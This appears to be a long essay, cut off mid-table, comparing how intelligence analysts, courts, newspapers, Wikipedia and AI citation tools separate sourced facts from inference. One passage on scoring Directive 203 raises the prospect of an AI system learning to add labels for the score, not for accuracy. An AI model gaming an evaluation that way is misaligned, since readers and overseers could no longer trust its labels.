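The first was the unclear scope of "we judge." The opening sentence begins "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programs, but the next, on chemical and biological weapons, doesn't include the phrase. A careful reader might assume that "we judge" covers both sentences, while a hurried one could take the second as an established fact. Labels on AI answers can cause the same confusion if readers can't tell where each label stops applying.

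Some labels were also wrong. The agencies had "high confidence" that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. Readers who trusted this label would have been more misled than those who ignored it.

The agencies also put important dissents far from the claims they concerned. On page 24, they wrote that a foreign government service had reported a plan by Niger to sell uranium to Iraq, and that they could not confirm whether Iraq had obtained any. This carefully labeled the claim as someone else's report. The State Department's intelligence bureau considered the claims about African uranium "highly dubious", but this dissent appeared 60 pages later, in an annex about aluminum tubes.

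A quote-only policy can't make up for a bad source, and neither can labels that describe how a statement relates to its source. Curveball's claims would still have been false if analysts had quoted them exactly. The WMD Commission considered the failure to test evidence rigorously one of the agencies' most serious failures.

### Assumptions built on assumptions

The Senate committee called it "layering" when analysts based a judgment mainly on earlier judgments rather than new reports. It accepted that this can be useful, but objected that the agencies' new judgments did not reflect the uncertainty of the earlier ones. For example, the agencies judged that Iraq had resumed making chemical agents and had stockpiled up to 500 metric tons. They based both claims largely on another judgment that Iraq might have been transporting chemical weapons.

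Uncertainty grows quickly over a chain of inferences. Suppose a conclusion requires three steps, and each has an 80% chance of being right if the previous ones are. The chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. On ODNI's scale, each step would be at least "likely", but the whole chain would have only a "roughly even chance" of being right. An analyst who treats each step as settled before taking the next will not notice this drop.

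A model can make the same mistake when it reasons through several steps or answers from documents another model wrote. The label "Inferred from Source 1" is misleading if Source 1 is itself an unlabeled inference.

Because Iraq had hidden weapons programs before, analysts began with the hypothesis that it was doing so again. The WMD Commission thought this reasonable, but found that over time the hypothesis "hardened into a presumption". Analysts then in effect required proof that Iraq did *not* have the weapons, and some treated contrary evidence as a sign of deception.

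In the clearest case, most agencies believed that Iraq wanted aluminum tubes for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but when Iraq said the new tubes were also for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. They had come to read the evidence assuming that Iraq was lying, so a rule to label assumptions would have helped only if someone had recognized that this was an assumption.

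### Labels lost along the way

In October 2002, the CIA also published an unclassified paper on the same subject, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*. Its wording is often almost identical to the classified estimate's, so the differences are easy to see.

| Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|
| "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programs | "Iraq has continued" them |
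| "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of four chemical agents | "Baghdad has begun renewed production" of chemical agents, "probably including" those four |
| "We judge that we are seeing only a portion" of Iraq's efforts | "Baghdad hides large portions" of them |
| "We lack specific information on many key aspects" of the programs | Because of Iraq's concealment, specific information on many aspects "is yet to be uncovered" |
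| Air Force intelligence "does not agree" that Iraq is developing drones mainly to deliver chemical or biological agents | "Most analysts" believe the drones are probably for delivering biological agents |

The first two changes turn an inference into a plain statement of fact, although the second also adds a "probably" about which agents Iraq was making. The third and fourth are harder to spot. The classified version describes the limits of the agencies' own knowledge, but the public paper presents those limits as something Iraq did, and "yet to be uncovered" suggests that there was something to find. In the last row, the public paper mentions that someone disagreed but omits that it was the Air Force's intelligence chief, whose specialists know aircraft.

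The Senate committee concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. In Britain, Lord Butler's July 2004 review found that the government's September 2002 public dossier on Iraq's weapons did not make clear enough how limited the underlying intelligence was. The review also warned that worst-case estimates could lose their caveats and become accepted wisdom.

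In *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, Prados points to a draft of the American paper from July 2002, before Congress had asked for the estimate, so the paper was not simply a careless summary. Some of its unqualified sentences may come from that draft, in which case nobody deleted "we judge" from them, though the effect on the public was the same.

Caveats also disappeared inside the government. The WMD Commission found that the short articles in the president's daily briefing contained little sign of doubt, and their headlines contained none. A series of articles on one topic could also look like growing confirmation even when every report came from the same source. When officials began to doubt Curveball, nobody told Secretary of State Colin Powell, who was then trying to remove questionable claims from his speech to the United Nations.

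Current rules do not fully prevent such losses. Under Directive 206, analysts should keep the sourcing in less classified versions of a report where possible, but must remove it from versions meant for the public. Newer technology may add to the problem. In the 2026 essay *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson argues that digital platforms that reward speed and easy reading can make it harder for analysts to show restraint.

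AI answers can also lose their labels when users paste them into emails or ask another model to shorten them. A label shown only as a color or an icon may not survive copying. Words such as "inferred from Sources 1 and 2" will survive copying, but a rewrite may drop them, as happened with "we judge." A system that summarizes labeled text would need an explicit instruction to keep the labels.

It is hard to say how much the missing words mattered, though anyone can compare the two documents and see how they differ. The inquiries started from an estimate already known to be wrong, and the WMD Commission acknowledged the danger of hindsight. One failure does not show how often agencies drop caveats from estimates that turn out to be right. It also does not show that better labels would have prevented the war, since officials who read the classified estimate already had many of the caveats and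 dissents.

### Testing the standards

A case history cannot show whether Directive 203 improves analysis, and there is little experimental evidence. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) began by asking whether two people who score the same report against the directive's standards reach the same result.

The raters were 15 people who had, or were working toward, a research degree in the humanities and had experience marking essays. Each scored 64 reports on four invented intelligence problems, using a slightly adapted version of ODNI's rating form. The form covered eight of the nine standards and described in detail what a report had to do to earn each grade. Before scoring, the raters spent two hours practicing with the form and discussing their disagreements until they seemed to agree on how to apply it.

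The raters still disagreed considerably. On the reliability statistic used, 1 means perfect agreement and values below 0.40 count as poor. A single rater's score had a reliability of 0.37. Averaging the scores of three raters raised this to 0.61, and averaging all 15 raised it to 0.90. A criterion on charts and other visuals caused part of the disagreement. Without it, the reliability of three raters' averaged scores rose to 0.76.

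These figures are for total scores, so they do not measure how well people agree on whether a given sentence is a judgment. But single raters also had only poor to fair reliability on the individual criteria, including the one on separating information from judgments. The raters were new to intelligence work. Experienced evaluators might be more consistent, although real reports would be harder to score than these self-contained exercises.

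The raters' comments may be more useful to designers of AI systems than the scores. Several complained that the form encouraged box-ticking. One felt that "it rewarded just putting headings and separating information", even when the author did this badly. If developers score an AI system on whether its labels are present, it could learn the same habit. Marcoci and colleagues also caution that even if the scores were consistent, a high score would not show that a report's conclusions were correct.

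Analysts may not use the standards as intended. A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, recalls working on thousands of assessments, only a tiny percentage of which used Directive 203's framework for probability. The writer thinks analysts prefer words such as "likely" and "unlikely" to specific percentages. Because those words are also on ODNI's scale, an analyst may write "likely" in the everyday sense while a reader who knows the directive takes it to mean 55% to 80%.

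Sherman Kent, a founder of the profession in the United States, described an early misunderstanding of this kind in a 1964 essay. A 1951 estimate had called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. A fixed scale should reduce that spread among people who know it, but a policymaker who has never seen the scale must interpret the word without it.

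Kent's anecdote is about authors, and the experiment by Marcoci's team tested evaluators, so neither shows whether policymakers notice the phrase "we judge" or trust a statement less because of it. *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* summarizes Mandel and Tetlock's call for scientific tests of the methods that agencies prescribe to improve analysts' judgments. To test labels, researchers could give some policymakers a report with its judgments marked and others the same report without the marks, then compare what the two groups believed and decided.

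## Professional records: law, journalism and Wikipedia

Courts, newspapers and Wikipedia also have rules on how far people may go beyond what they saw or read. Courts forbid some inferences and permit others, depending on who is speaking. Newspapers may publish almost any inference if readers can tell it from fact. Wikipedia forbids its authors to add their own conclusions. Researchers have tested whether newspaper readers notice and understand labels.

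### Witnesses in England and Wales

In civil cases in England and Wales, most witnesses first give their evidence in a signed statement. The Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 32* requires them to show which parts come from their own knowledge and which are "matters of information or belief", and to give the source for the latter.

For a witness, "own knowledge" means what she personally saw, heard or thought. A fact she once read counts as information, and so would nearly everything a language model learned in training. The term has a different meaning when it is used as a provenance label.

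Suppose a warehouse manager gives evidence about a load of spoiled fish:

> The truck arrived at 4 p.m., and the fish smelled rotten. The driver, Tom Hale, told me the cooling had failed at noon. Based on the truck's temperature log, I believe the heat spoiled the fish.

The first sentence states her own knowledge, the second states information and the third states a belief. She names a source for both the information and the belief.

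The witness must also sign a statement of truth, which warns that making a false statement without an honest belief in its truth can lead to proceedings for contempt of court. The court may refuse a statement that breaks the rules on form, but a party can often correct the fault. Civil Litigation Brief's *Giving the source of information and belief in witness statements* (2021) describes a case in which the judge criticized a defendant's evidence for this kind of omission. The defendant had corrected the omission by the second judgment, and its application succeeded.

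A stricter rule, the Ministry of Justice's Practice Direction 57AC, has applied since April 2021 to trials in the Business and Property Courts, which hear commercial disputes. It followed complaints from judges about witness evidence, according to Littleton Chambers' *Are these really your own words?* (2021). Trial witnesses may state only relevant facts of which they have personal knowledge. The manager could report what the driver told her, as long as she named him. But she could not argue the case or comment on other evidence, so she would have to cut her sentence about the log. The court can read the log itself, and the lawyers can argue about what it shows.

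This rule also allows for honest mistakes about where a memory came from. It describes memory as "fluid and malleable" and says people may not notice when theirs has been altered. Witnesses must therefore list the documents they looked at while preparing their statements. On important disputed points, they should also say whether a document refreshed their memory. The list gives the other side some evidence, besides the witness's own impression, of what may have influenced her.

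### Expert witnesses

A food scientist could tell a court that heat spoiled a truckload of fish, even if she never saw the truck. Under the Ministry of Justice's Practice Direction 35, she must make clear in her report which facts are within her own knowledge, list the material she relied on, and say who carried out any tests. If experts disagree about the question, she must summarize the range of opinion and give reasons for her own view. She must also say when a question falls outside her expertise.

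In her statement of truth, she confirms that the facts within her own knowledge are true and that her opinions are her "true and complete professional opinions". She doesn't vouch for facts that others supplied, such as the readings in the temperature log. If the log turns out to be wrong, a reader of her report can see which conclusions depended on it.

This comes close to a full labeling policy, but the court also relies on other rules. The Ministry of Justice's *Part 35* gives experts an overriding duty to the court, lets the parties put written questions to them, and restricts how much expert evidence the parties may use.

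### The American rules

The Federal Rules of Evidence control what a jury hears in a federal trial, and they rely more on excluding evidence than on labeling it. Rule 602 limits ordinary witnesses to matters within their personal knowledge. Rule 802 generally excludes hearsay, a statement someone made outside the current trial that a party offers as proof of what the statement asserts.

Even so, ordinary witnesses may draw some inferences. Rule 701 allows an opinion if it rests rationally on what the witness perceived, helps the jury, and does not require specialized knowledge. Ordinary testimony would be almost impossible if the law forbade every inference. The manager, for example, could hardly say that the fish smelled rotten, because "rotten" is a conclusion from a smell.

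Rule 702 lets experts go further, but only if the party calling them first shows the judge that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. Under Rule 703, experts may also rely on facts they did not observe, and even on inadmissible evidence, if others in their field would reasonably do so.

The table applies the three sets of rules to the spoiled fish.

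| Statement | Practice Direction 32 | Business-court trial | US federal trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager: the truck arrived at 4 p.m. | Marked as own knowledge | Allowed | Allowed |
| Manager: the driver said the cooling failed at noon | Marked as information from the driver | Allowed as hearsay if relevant | Usually barred as proof that it failed then |
| Manager: the log shows that heat spoiled the fish | Marked as belief, with the log as its source | Barred | Barred if it takes specialized knowledge |
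| Food scientist: heat spoiled the fish | Covered by the rules for experts | Allowed in an expert report | Allowed if it meets Rule 702 |

Each cell in the table is a simplification. For example, an American court could admit the driver's remark against the trucking company if he was its employee and was talking about his work. In England, marking a statement as belief does not guarantee that a court will accept it as proof.

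### Why it matters who is speaking

The manager and the food scientist could reach the same conclusion from the same log, but only the scientist may offer it as evidence at trial. One reason, according to a court quoted in the treatise section *§ 25.04 Opinion Based on Nonrecord Facts*, is that an expert can judge what is a reliable basis for an opinion. A jury or an ordinary witness may not be able to tell whether a temperature log is reliable.

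The other reason is cross-examination, in which the opposing side's lawyer questions the witness. Rule 703's drafters gave the example of a physician who makes life-and-death decisions based on nurses' reports, hospital records and X-rays. They concluded, as quoted in the Minnesota Legislature's notes on its rules, that this judgment, "expertly performed and subject to cross-examination", should be enough for a court. Hearsay is not subject to cross-examination, because the person who made the original statement is not there to be questioned.

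Cross-examination partly takes the place of labels. Rule 705 lets an expert state an opinion without first giving the facts behind it, although the opposing lawyer can ask for them. If those facts would otherwise be inadmissible, Rule 703 limits when the expert's own side may reveal them. A jury may therefore hear an inference without its premises, which a provenance label is meant to prevent. Critics cited in *§ 25.04* object that jurors may not understand what the opinion is based on. They add that in criminal cases, where the parties often exchange less information before trial, the opposing lawyer may not know either until cross-examination begins.

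In notes on opinion testimony archived by govinfo, the drafters assumed that cross-examination and argument "will point up the weakness" of a broad assertion. This is a lawyer's judgment rather than an experimental finding. Under Practice Direction 35, English courts do not allow questioning of an assessor, a specialist who advises the judge, though the parties receive copies of any report the assessor prepares.

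### Evidence from AI systems

American rule-makers have run into this problem with AI, because nobody can cross-examine a program. A witness who only pressed the button might present the result of a facial recognition search. In 2025, the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules proposed Rule 707, which would hold such output to the standards of Rule 702 even if no expert testified. Its chair, Furman, explained in the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2025) that the committee also considered a note encouraging judges to warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable, or unreliable, simply because a machine produced it.

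After public comment, the committee decided not to proceed with that version. Furman's redraft in the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) would ordinarily require an expert, whom the opposing side could question, to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof. But the project may not survive, since Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" it.

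The law professor Jeffrey Bellin has suggested treating AI statements as hearsay instead. In an abstract reproduced in Solum's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Courts usually stop witnesses from repeating what another person told them. Bellin would extend that rule to machines and use its exceptions to help courts decide which AI statements to admit. Furman's committee thought the present hearsay rule probably doesn't apply, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination.

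The Civil Justice Council, an advisory body in England and Wales, has recommended labeling evidence with declarations about AI. Witnesses of fact would declare that no AI tool had generated or influenced the substance of their statements, and experts would declare their use of AI (Carolino, 2026, *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*). The aim is to protect the witness's own account, since some people told the council that AI might "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence" (Local Government Lawyer, *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI*).

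But "influenced" is hard to define. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* worried that even routine preparation and research could count as influence. If a witness asked a chatbot to correct her grammar and it changed "may have failed" to "failed", she might have to decide whether the change was one of style or substance.

### Comment, conjecture and fact in the press

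Most of Britain's national newspapers follow the Editors' Code of Practice, which the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) enforces. Its first clause, on accuracy, allows newspapers to campaign but requires them to "distinguish clearly between comment, conjecture and fact". Conjecture is the closest of the three to an inference. The code does not require a particular label, so a newspaper can make the distinction through wording, layout or a heading such as "Opinion".

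In the United States, the equivalent duties are voluntary. The Society of Professional Journalists' code of ethics tells journalists to "label advocacy and commentary". The American Society of News Editors' statement of principles also called for newspapers to identify articles containing opinion or personal interpretation. Unlike IPSO, which can order its members to print corrections, neither organization can order a newspaper to print one.

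Labeling an article as opinion does not excuse a false factual claim in it. In January 2019, Boris Johnson wrote in a *Daily Telegraph* column that the public preferred leaving the European Union without a deal "by some margin". After a reader complained, the newspaper argued that the column was plainly polemical and that nobody would mistake it for a serious factual analysis. The press regulator, IPSO, ruled that Johnson was entitled to his opinion but had made a claim about polling that the polls did not support, and it required a correction.

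Libel law is similar. Under England's Defamation Act 2013, someone can defend a damaging statement as honest opinion only if it indicated, at least in general terms, what the opinion was based on, and if an honest person could have held that opinion given the facts at the time. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Supreme Court rejected a blanket exemption for opinion, reasoning that "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" can imply knowledge of facts and do as much damage as the bare accusation. In both countries, clearly stating the facts behind an opinion protects a writer more than calling it an opinion.

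### Whether readers can tell fact from opinion

Mitchell, Gottfried and colleagues at the Pew Research Center tested 5,035 American adults in *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* (2018). Participants read five factual statements and five opinions, along with two borderline statements that the researchers scored separately. A statement counted as factual if evidence could prove or disprove it, whether or not it was true.

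Only 26% classified all five factual statements correctly, and 35% classified all five opinions correctly. Someone guessing at random would get all five right about 3% of the time. In each group, most people got at least three of five right, but guessing would do that half the time.

The mistakes were partly political. Among Democrats, 89% correctly classified the statement that Barack Obama was born in the United States as factual, compared with 63% of Republicans. But 37% of Democrats mistook the opinion that a $15 minimum wage is essential to the economy for a fact, compared with 17% of Republicans. People who wrongly called a factual statement an opinion also tended to disagree with it, so some participants may have taken "factual" to mean "true", despite the instructions.

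Mettler and Mondak found similar problems in *Fact-opinion differentiation* (2024), which asked 2,500 Americans to classify 12 statements as fact or opinion. About 46% of participants did no better than they would have by flipping a coin. Mistakes often favored the participant's own party, so at least some of them were not random.

These results suggest that readers need labels, because many cannot make the distinction unaided, but also that some will misunderstand the label "opinion" to mean "something I disagree with".

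The studies are only indirect evidence about labels for inferences, though. "Heat spoiled the fish" is an inference, but it is also a factual statement by Pew's definition, because evidence could disprove it. Someone could score perfectly on Pew's test and still not know whether a reporter had read that sentence in a laboratory report or inferred it from a temperature log.

### Whether readers notice the labels

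Many news sites have not labeled articles consistently. In *News or Opinion? Online, It's Hard to Tell* (2017), Iannucci reported on a review of 49 American news organizations by Duke University's Reporters' Lab. Only about 40% labeled article types, and most of those did so only in their opinion sections. A reader on such a site could not safely assume that an unlabeled article was straight news.

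Readers also miss labels. The Center for Media Engagement at the University of Texas at Austin tested labels such as "news", "analysis" and "opinion" in *Story Labels Alone Don't Increase Trust*. Nearly half the participants did not notice whether the story had a label, and those who thought they had noticed were often wrong about which label it was. The labels did not affect how much people trusted the story. A longer explanation within the story was easier to remember than a single word above the headline.

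Research on advertising shows that a label's position can affect whether readers notice it. For *Going Native* (2016), Wojdynski and Evans showed 242 people an advertisement that looked like a news article and carried a disclosure. Only 17 of them recognized it as advertising. In a second experiment, which used eye tracking, about 90% of participants looked at a disclosure in the middle of the article, compared with 40% for one at the top. Readers probably skip the top of a web page because they expect menus and banners there. An "analysis" label differs from a disclosure of payment, but it also has to be noticed to have any effect.

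### Wikipedia's ban on original research

Wikipedia is probably the largest working example of a rule against inference. Its policy *No original research* requires everything an article states to have a reliable published source. The policy also forbids synthesis, or combining sources to state or imply a conclusion that none of them states. If one source says A and another says B, an editor may not write "therefore C" unless a reliable source has already made that argument about the same subject.

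The policy gives an example of two sentences about the United Nations. One says that the organization aims to maintain peace, *but* that there have been 160 wars since its creation. The other uses the same two facts but says that there have been *only* 160 wars. The first suggests that the organization has failed and the second that it has succeeded. Both break the rule, even though neither states its conclusion.

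Wikipedia's rule is stricter than a quote-only policy in one way. A quote-only policy could leave the two quotations about Mara Lind side by side, but a Wikipedia editor could not place them together to suggest that she was not in the clinical trial.

In other ways, Wikipedia is more lenient. Editors are supposed to paraphrase, and translating a source faithfully does not count as original research. They may also do routine calculations, such as converting units or working out George Harrison's age when his first solo album came out, if other editors agree that the result is correct and meaningful. Editors can also describe what a primary source plainly says, such as the plot of a novel, but they need a secondary source to interpret it.

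Wikipedia's ban applies only to editors' own inferences. They can report a historian's inference if they label it as the historian's. Anyone who suspects a breach can add the tag "original research?" to a sentence, which warns readers until someone finds a source or deletes the sentence.

### Why Wikipedia forbids, and what it costs

Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales has said that the site's rule against original research began mainly as a way to deal with people promoting eccentric theories of physics. Volunteers could not settle whether each theory was right, because that takes expertise, but most could check whether a reputable journal had published it.

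It also suits a site where most authors are anonymous. A court can question the food scientist about her qualifications and reasoning, but a Wikipedia reader usually doesn't know who wrote a sentence, and the author may have left years ago. Even when editors claim expertise, the claim is hard to check. In 2007, a prominent editor known as Essjay, who had claimed to be a professor of religion, was found to be a 24-year-old without the degrees he had described. Readers would have had no good reason to trust an inference that depended on his authority, but anyone could still check his citations.

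The drawback is that Wikipedia can reject corrections from people who know more than the published sources. In a 2012 open letter in *The New Yorker*, the novelist Philip Roth complained that Wikipedia misstated the inspiration for his novel *The Human Stain*. An administrator had told him that his word was not enough without secondary sources. Once the letter was published, editors could cite it.

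The historian Timothy Messer-Kruse tried to correct Wikipedia's article on the 1886 trial that followed the Haymarket bombing in Chicago. The article said that prosecutors had offered no evidence connecting the defendants to the bombing, and Messer-Kruse had studied the trial records. According to his essay *The "Undue Weight" of Truth on Wikipedia* (2012), editors first told him to wait until he had published his findings. After his book appeared, they objected that it represented a minority view.

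Both disputes involved Wikipedia's sourcing rules more broadly, not just the ban on synthesis, and we can't tell from well-known complaints how often the rules keep out something true. Keeping out a true inference also does less harm on Wikipedia than it would for many other authors, because a scholar can publish the inference elsewhere and Wikipedia can cite it later, though that doesn't help someone who needs an answer today.

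### When to label and when to forbid

Professions tend to permit inference when the speaker has a skill the audience lacks and someone can hold the speaker to account. Expert witnesses meet both conditions, as do intelligence analysts under Directive 203, whose superiors know who they are and can question their reasoning. Wikipedia's editors may well have the skill, but readers can't confirm it or question them.

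Forbidding inference also does less harm when it passes the task to someone better qualified than when it leaves the task undone. A business court can forbid the warehouse manager to interpret the log because the judge can read it and hear from lawyers and, if necessary, an expert. Wikipedia can wait for a historian to draw the conclusion. A president who needs to know whether another country is about to attack cannot wait, and may have nobody better placed than the analysts to work it out.

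Newspapers fit this pattern less well. Columnists often have no special expertise, and readers cannot cross-examine them. Newspapers publish columnists' opinions anyway because a free press has to allow comment, so in practice they choose only whether to label it. Their use of labels is therefore weak evidence that labels work.

The professions that permit inference also rarely rely on labels alone. An expert witness in England who lies about what she knows first-hand can face contempt proceedings, and an American judge examines an expert's methods before the jury hears the opinion. Newspaper readers, by contrast, usually have only the word "analysis" above a headline, which they may not notice.

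## Observation of deployed AI systems and their instructions

In an AI product, the rule about going beyond the sources is usually a few sentences in the prompt, the text that the developer sends to the model along with the user's question. No editor or judge reviews the model's answer, so it matters whether anything besides the model checks it. AI companies publish some of their recommended prompts and explain how their citation features work. These documents show what each system is supposed to do and who or what decides how each sentence is labeled.

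### Quotes first, then claims

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggests two ways for developers to limit an answer to what Claude can support with quotes from its sources. For long documents, Claude can first copy the relevant passages word for word, then use only those passages for its task. If it finds none, it writes "No relevant quotes found." Alternatively, Claude can draft an answer first, then delete each claim it can't support with a quote and leave empty square brackets in its place.

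The empty brackets are a kind of label. In the answer about Mara Lind and the clinical trial, a reader would see the two facts from the sources and two pairs of empty brackets. The reader could tell from the brackets that the model had drafted more than it could quote, but not whether the missing sentences were sound inferences or inventions.

With both methods, the model that writes the answer also enforces the rule. A developer can add code that searches the documents for each quotation, but Anthropic's sample prompts don't include such code.

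One of those prompts also shows how hard it is to keep a model's own knowledge out of its answers. Claude has to review a company's privacy policy for compliance with European and Californian privacy law, using only quotes from the policy. But a privacy policy doesn't normally reproduce the laws, so Claude has to rely on what it learned about them in training. It can't do the task if it follows the instruction literally, and a sensible reading leads to an answer that mixes exact quotes with unmarked legal knowledge. The developer could avoid this by supplying the text of the laws as well.

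Google's NotebookLM, which answers questions about documents users upload, applies a similar rule to every chat. According to Google's *Use chat in NotebookLM*, answers use only data from the user's sources, unless the user explicitly asks for something more creative. The citations are direct quotes. A reader can hover over one to see the quoted text, or select it to open the source at that point.

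The answer itself can still paraphrase or combine what the sources say. If someone uploaded the two documents about Lind, NotebookLM could conclude that she was not in the trial and cite both. Whether that breaks the rule depends on whether "using data" from a source includes drawing conclusions from it.

In an older help page, Google described a citation as text that "was used by NotebookLM to build the response". This wording implies that the answer depended on the text, which is a stronger claim than that the text supports the answer. The newer wording, that NotebookLM uses quotes "as citations to answer your questions", is vaguer. Neither description explains how Google would know which text the model used, or whether the quotes are picked by the model that writes the answer or by a separate program.

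NotebookLM users can run a rough removal test by excluding a source with a checkbox, starting a new chat and asking the same question again. If the answer stays the same, it did not depend on that source, though it may have come from another one. The new chat is needed because NotebookLM also draws on the conversation so far, according to Google's *Frequently asked questions*, so the model could otherwise repeat its earlier answer.

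### Software that guarantees the pointer

Anthropic also offers developers a feature called Citations, which gives part of the work to ordinary software. As Anthropic describes it, the process has three steps:

1. Software splits each document into sentences, or into larger pieces that the developer chooses.
2. Claude writes the answer and marks, in a fixed format, which pieces support which claim.
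3. Software converts these marks into locations in the documents and copies out the text found there.

Because software copies the cited text, Claude can't misquote it or cite a passage that doesn't exist. But Claude still chooses the passage, so the passage may not support the claim. The format also doesn't mark paraphrase and inference differently, so the inference that Lind was not in the trial could have two valid citations and look exactly like a paraphrase.

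Claude's answer arrives in blocks of text, some with citations and some without. In Anthropic's example, the uncited blocks contain only connecting words such as "According to the document". Claude could also put a claim from its own knowledge in an uncited block, and the format would not distinguish that claim from connecting words.

A missing citation may be weak evidence of where a claim came from. In 2025 documentation, Anthropic warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might cite less than other Claude models unless developers explicitly asked for citations. It also observed that Claude rarely cited anything when developers asked for a specific answer structure, unless they told it to use citations within that structure.

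OpenAI's sample code for reading citation markers checks that each source identifier contains only permitted characters. A well-formed identifier for a file that the search never returned would pass this check, so the developer has to catch the error when looking up the source.

OpenAI's sample prompts also differ on where citations go. One puts them at the end of a paragraph unless the paragraph is long, and another puts them at the end of each supported sentence. An uncited sentence in the middle of a paragraph may share the citation at the end under the first rule, but should have no source under the second. A reader who sees only the answer doesn't know which rule the developer chose.

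### Instructions to label inferences

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* contains "grounding rules" that developers can paste into a prompt. Under these rules, the model should base its claims only on the supplied text or its tool results. If a statement is an inference rather than a directly supported fact, the model should "label it as an inference". If the material is insufficient, it should narrow the answer or say that it can't support the claim.

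These rules combine the two policies by permitting labeled inferences but forbidding the model's own knowledge. The sentence saying Lind was not in the trial would stay, marked as an inference, and the remark about consent rules would be cut. The writing model decides what counts as an inference, and the rules don't specify how to treat a paraphrase that slightly changes the meaning.

The grounding rules are optional, and a developer could easily miss them. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.4* recommends three default additions to the prompt for research tools, but the grounding rules are not among them. The three cover how to conduct research, how to cite, and what to do when a search finds nothing. A developer who adds only these tells the model never to invent a citation but doesn't tell it to label inferences.

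OpenAI's guides for later models don't repeat the rule, although some contain related advice:

| Model | Related advice in OpenAI's guide |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Label assumptions in drafts that have little citable support |
| GPT-5.6 | None on labeling, but a general recommendation to shorten prompts |
| GPT-6 | When an instruction file makes the model stop or change course, quote the instruction and distinguish its explicit requirements from the model's interpretation |
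| GPT-6.2 | State any assumptions made in order to continue a task |

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* gives advice similar to the distinction between "quoted" and "inferred", but it applies to the model's instructions instead of its sources. *Using GPT-6.2*, the current guide in December 2026, gives advice about gaps in the user's request. A model can follow that advice fully and still present a conclusion about Lind as if a document had stated it.

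In its guide for GPT-5.5, OpenAI cautions that a lack of evidence should not automatically become a factual "no". For example, if neither document listed the trial's participants, the model should not conclude that Lind was not among them.

It isn't clear why the general rule disappeared. The recent guides mostly offer prompts for problems that OpenAI has noticed in a particular model, so newer models may label inferences without a reminder. Or OpenAI may have dropped the rule to keep prompts short. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10% to 15% in a sample of internal coding tests, but it also advises developers to keep guidance that a product requires or that fixes a measured problem. A developer who wants inferences labeled would have to test whether the model does so without the instruction.

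### A label for the model's memory

Ai2 Scholar QA, a free tool that answers research questions from scientific papers, has a label for the model's own knowledge. Singh, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Ai2 Scholar QA*, describe how it produces a report:

1. *Search.* Software retrieves up to 256 passages and 20 abstracts, and a ranking program keeps the 50 best results.
2. *Extract quotes.* A language model goes through one paper at a time, copies out the text that helps answer the question, and discards papers it judges irrelevant.
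3. *Cluster.* The model plans the sections of the report without using the quotes, then assigns each section any number of quotes, including none.
4. *Write.* The model writes the sections one after another. It can use the quotes for that section, the sections it has already written, and the abstracts of papers that the quotes cite.

The model has to cite a source for each claim. When a claim comes from its own knowledge, it cites "LLM Memory" instead of a paper. ("LLM" stands for large language model.)

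Because the model plans the report without the quotes, some sections may have none. Suppose someone asks how ravens find food they have hidden, the model plans an introduction to ravens, and all the quotes describe experiments. The introduction would then have no quotes, and the model would write it entirely from memory.

When a section has no supplied quotes, the software could add the "LLM Memory" label automatically instead of relying on the model's own report, because it has a record of which quotes it supplied. The label could still be wrong, since the model could repeat a fact from an earlier section that did have sources. In a section with quotes, only the writing model can identify which sentences came from memory, and no later step checks its labels.

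Readers may also miss the label, because at first they see only each section's title, a short summary and the number of sources it cites. Singh and colleagues don't say whether the summaries include the memory label. Someone who reads only the summaries may not find out which statements rest on the model's knowledge, although a source count of zero would be a clue.

### Why the quotes-only version failed

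In early experiments, Singh and colleagues restricted Scholar QA to summarizing the extracted quotes. When the search found no relevant passages, the system discussed the quotes it had instead of answering the question. Users also needed background that the quotes might not supply. The team tested Scholar QA on 100 computer science questions. Experts had listed what a good answer to each question should contain, and more than 30% of these lists included background information. The team therefore let the model write from memory when it lacked relevant passages, with a label on that text, and had every report begin with an introduction.

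This is direct evidence that a form of the quote-only policy can leave users without an answer. The researchers published scores only for the newer version, so we can't tell how much the change helped.

Another comparison from the same test suggests that sources did not clearly improve the content of the answers. On the experts' lists, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 58.0 within Scholar QA and 61.5 from memory alone, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 52.6 within Scholar QA and 50.4 from memory. These gaps may be noise, since an AI judge graded the answers and its scores varied between runs. When the team retested another system, its total score was about four points lower than its developers had reported.

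Both models scored higher overall in Scholar QA (61.9 against 55.9 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet), partly because the test also credits citations. So the main advantage of the sources may have been that readers could check the answers.

### What an unmarked sentence means

None of these systems labels every sentence as quoted, paraphrased, inferred or drawn from the model's own knowledge. They label some statements, and readers have to work out which kind the others are.

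| System | Who assigns the label | What the reader sees | What an unmarked sentence should mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's quote-and-delete prompt | The writing model | Brackets where the model deleted a claim | A quote supports it |
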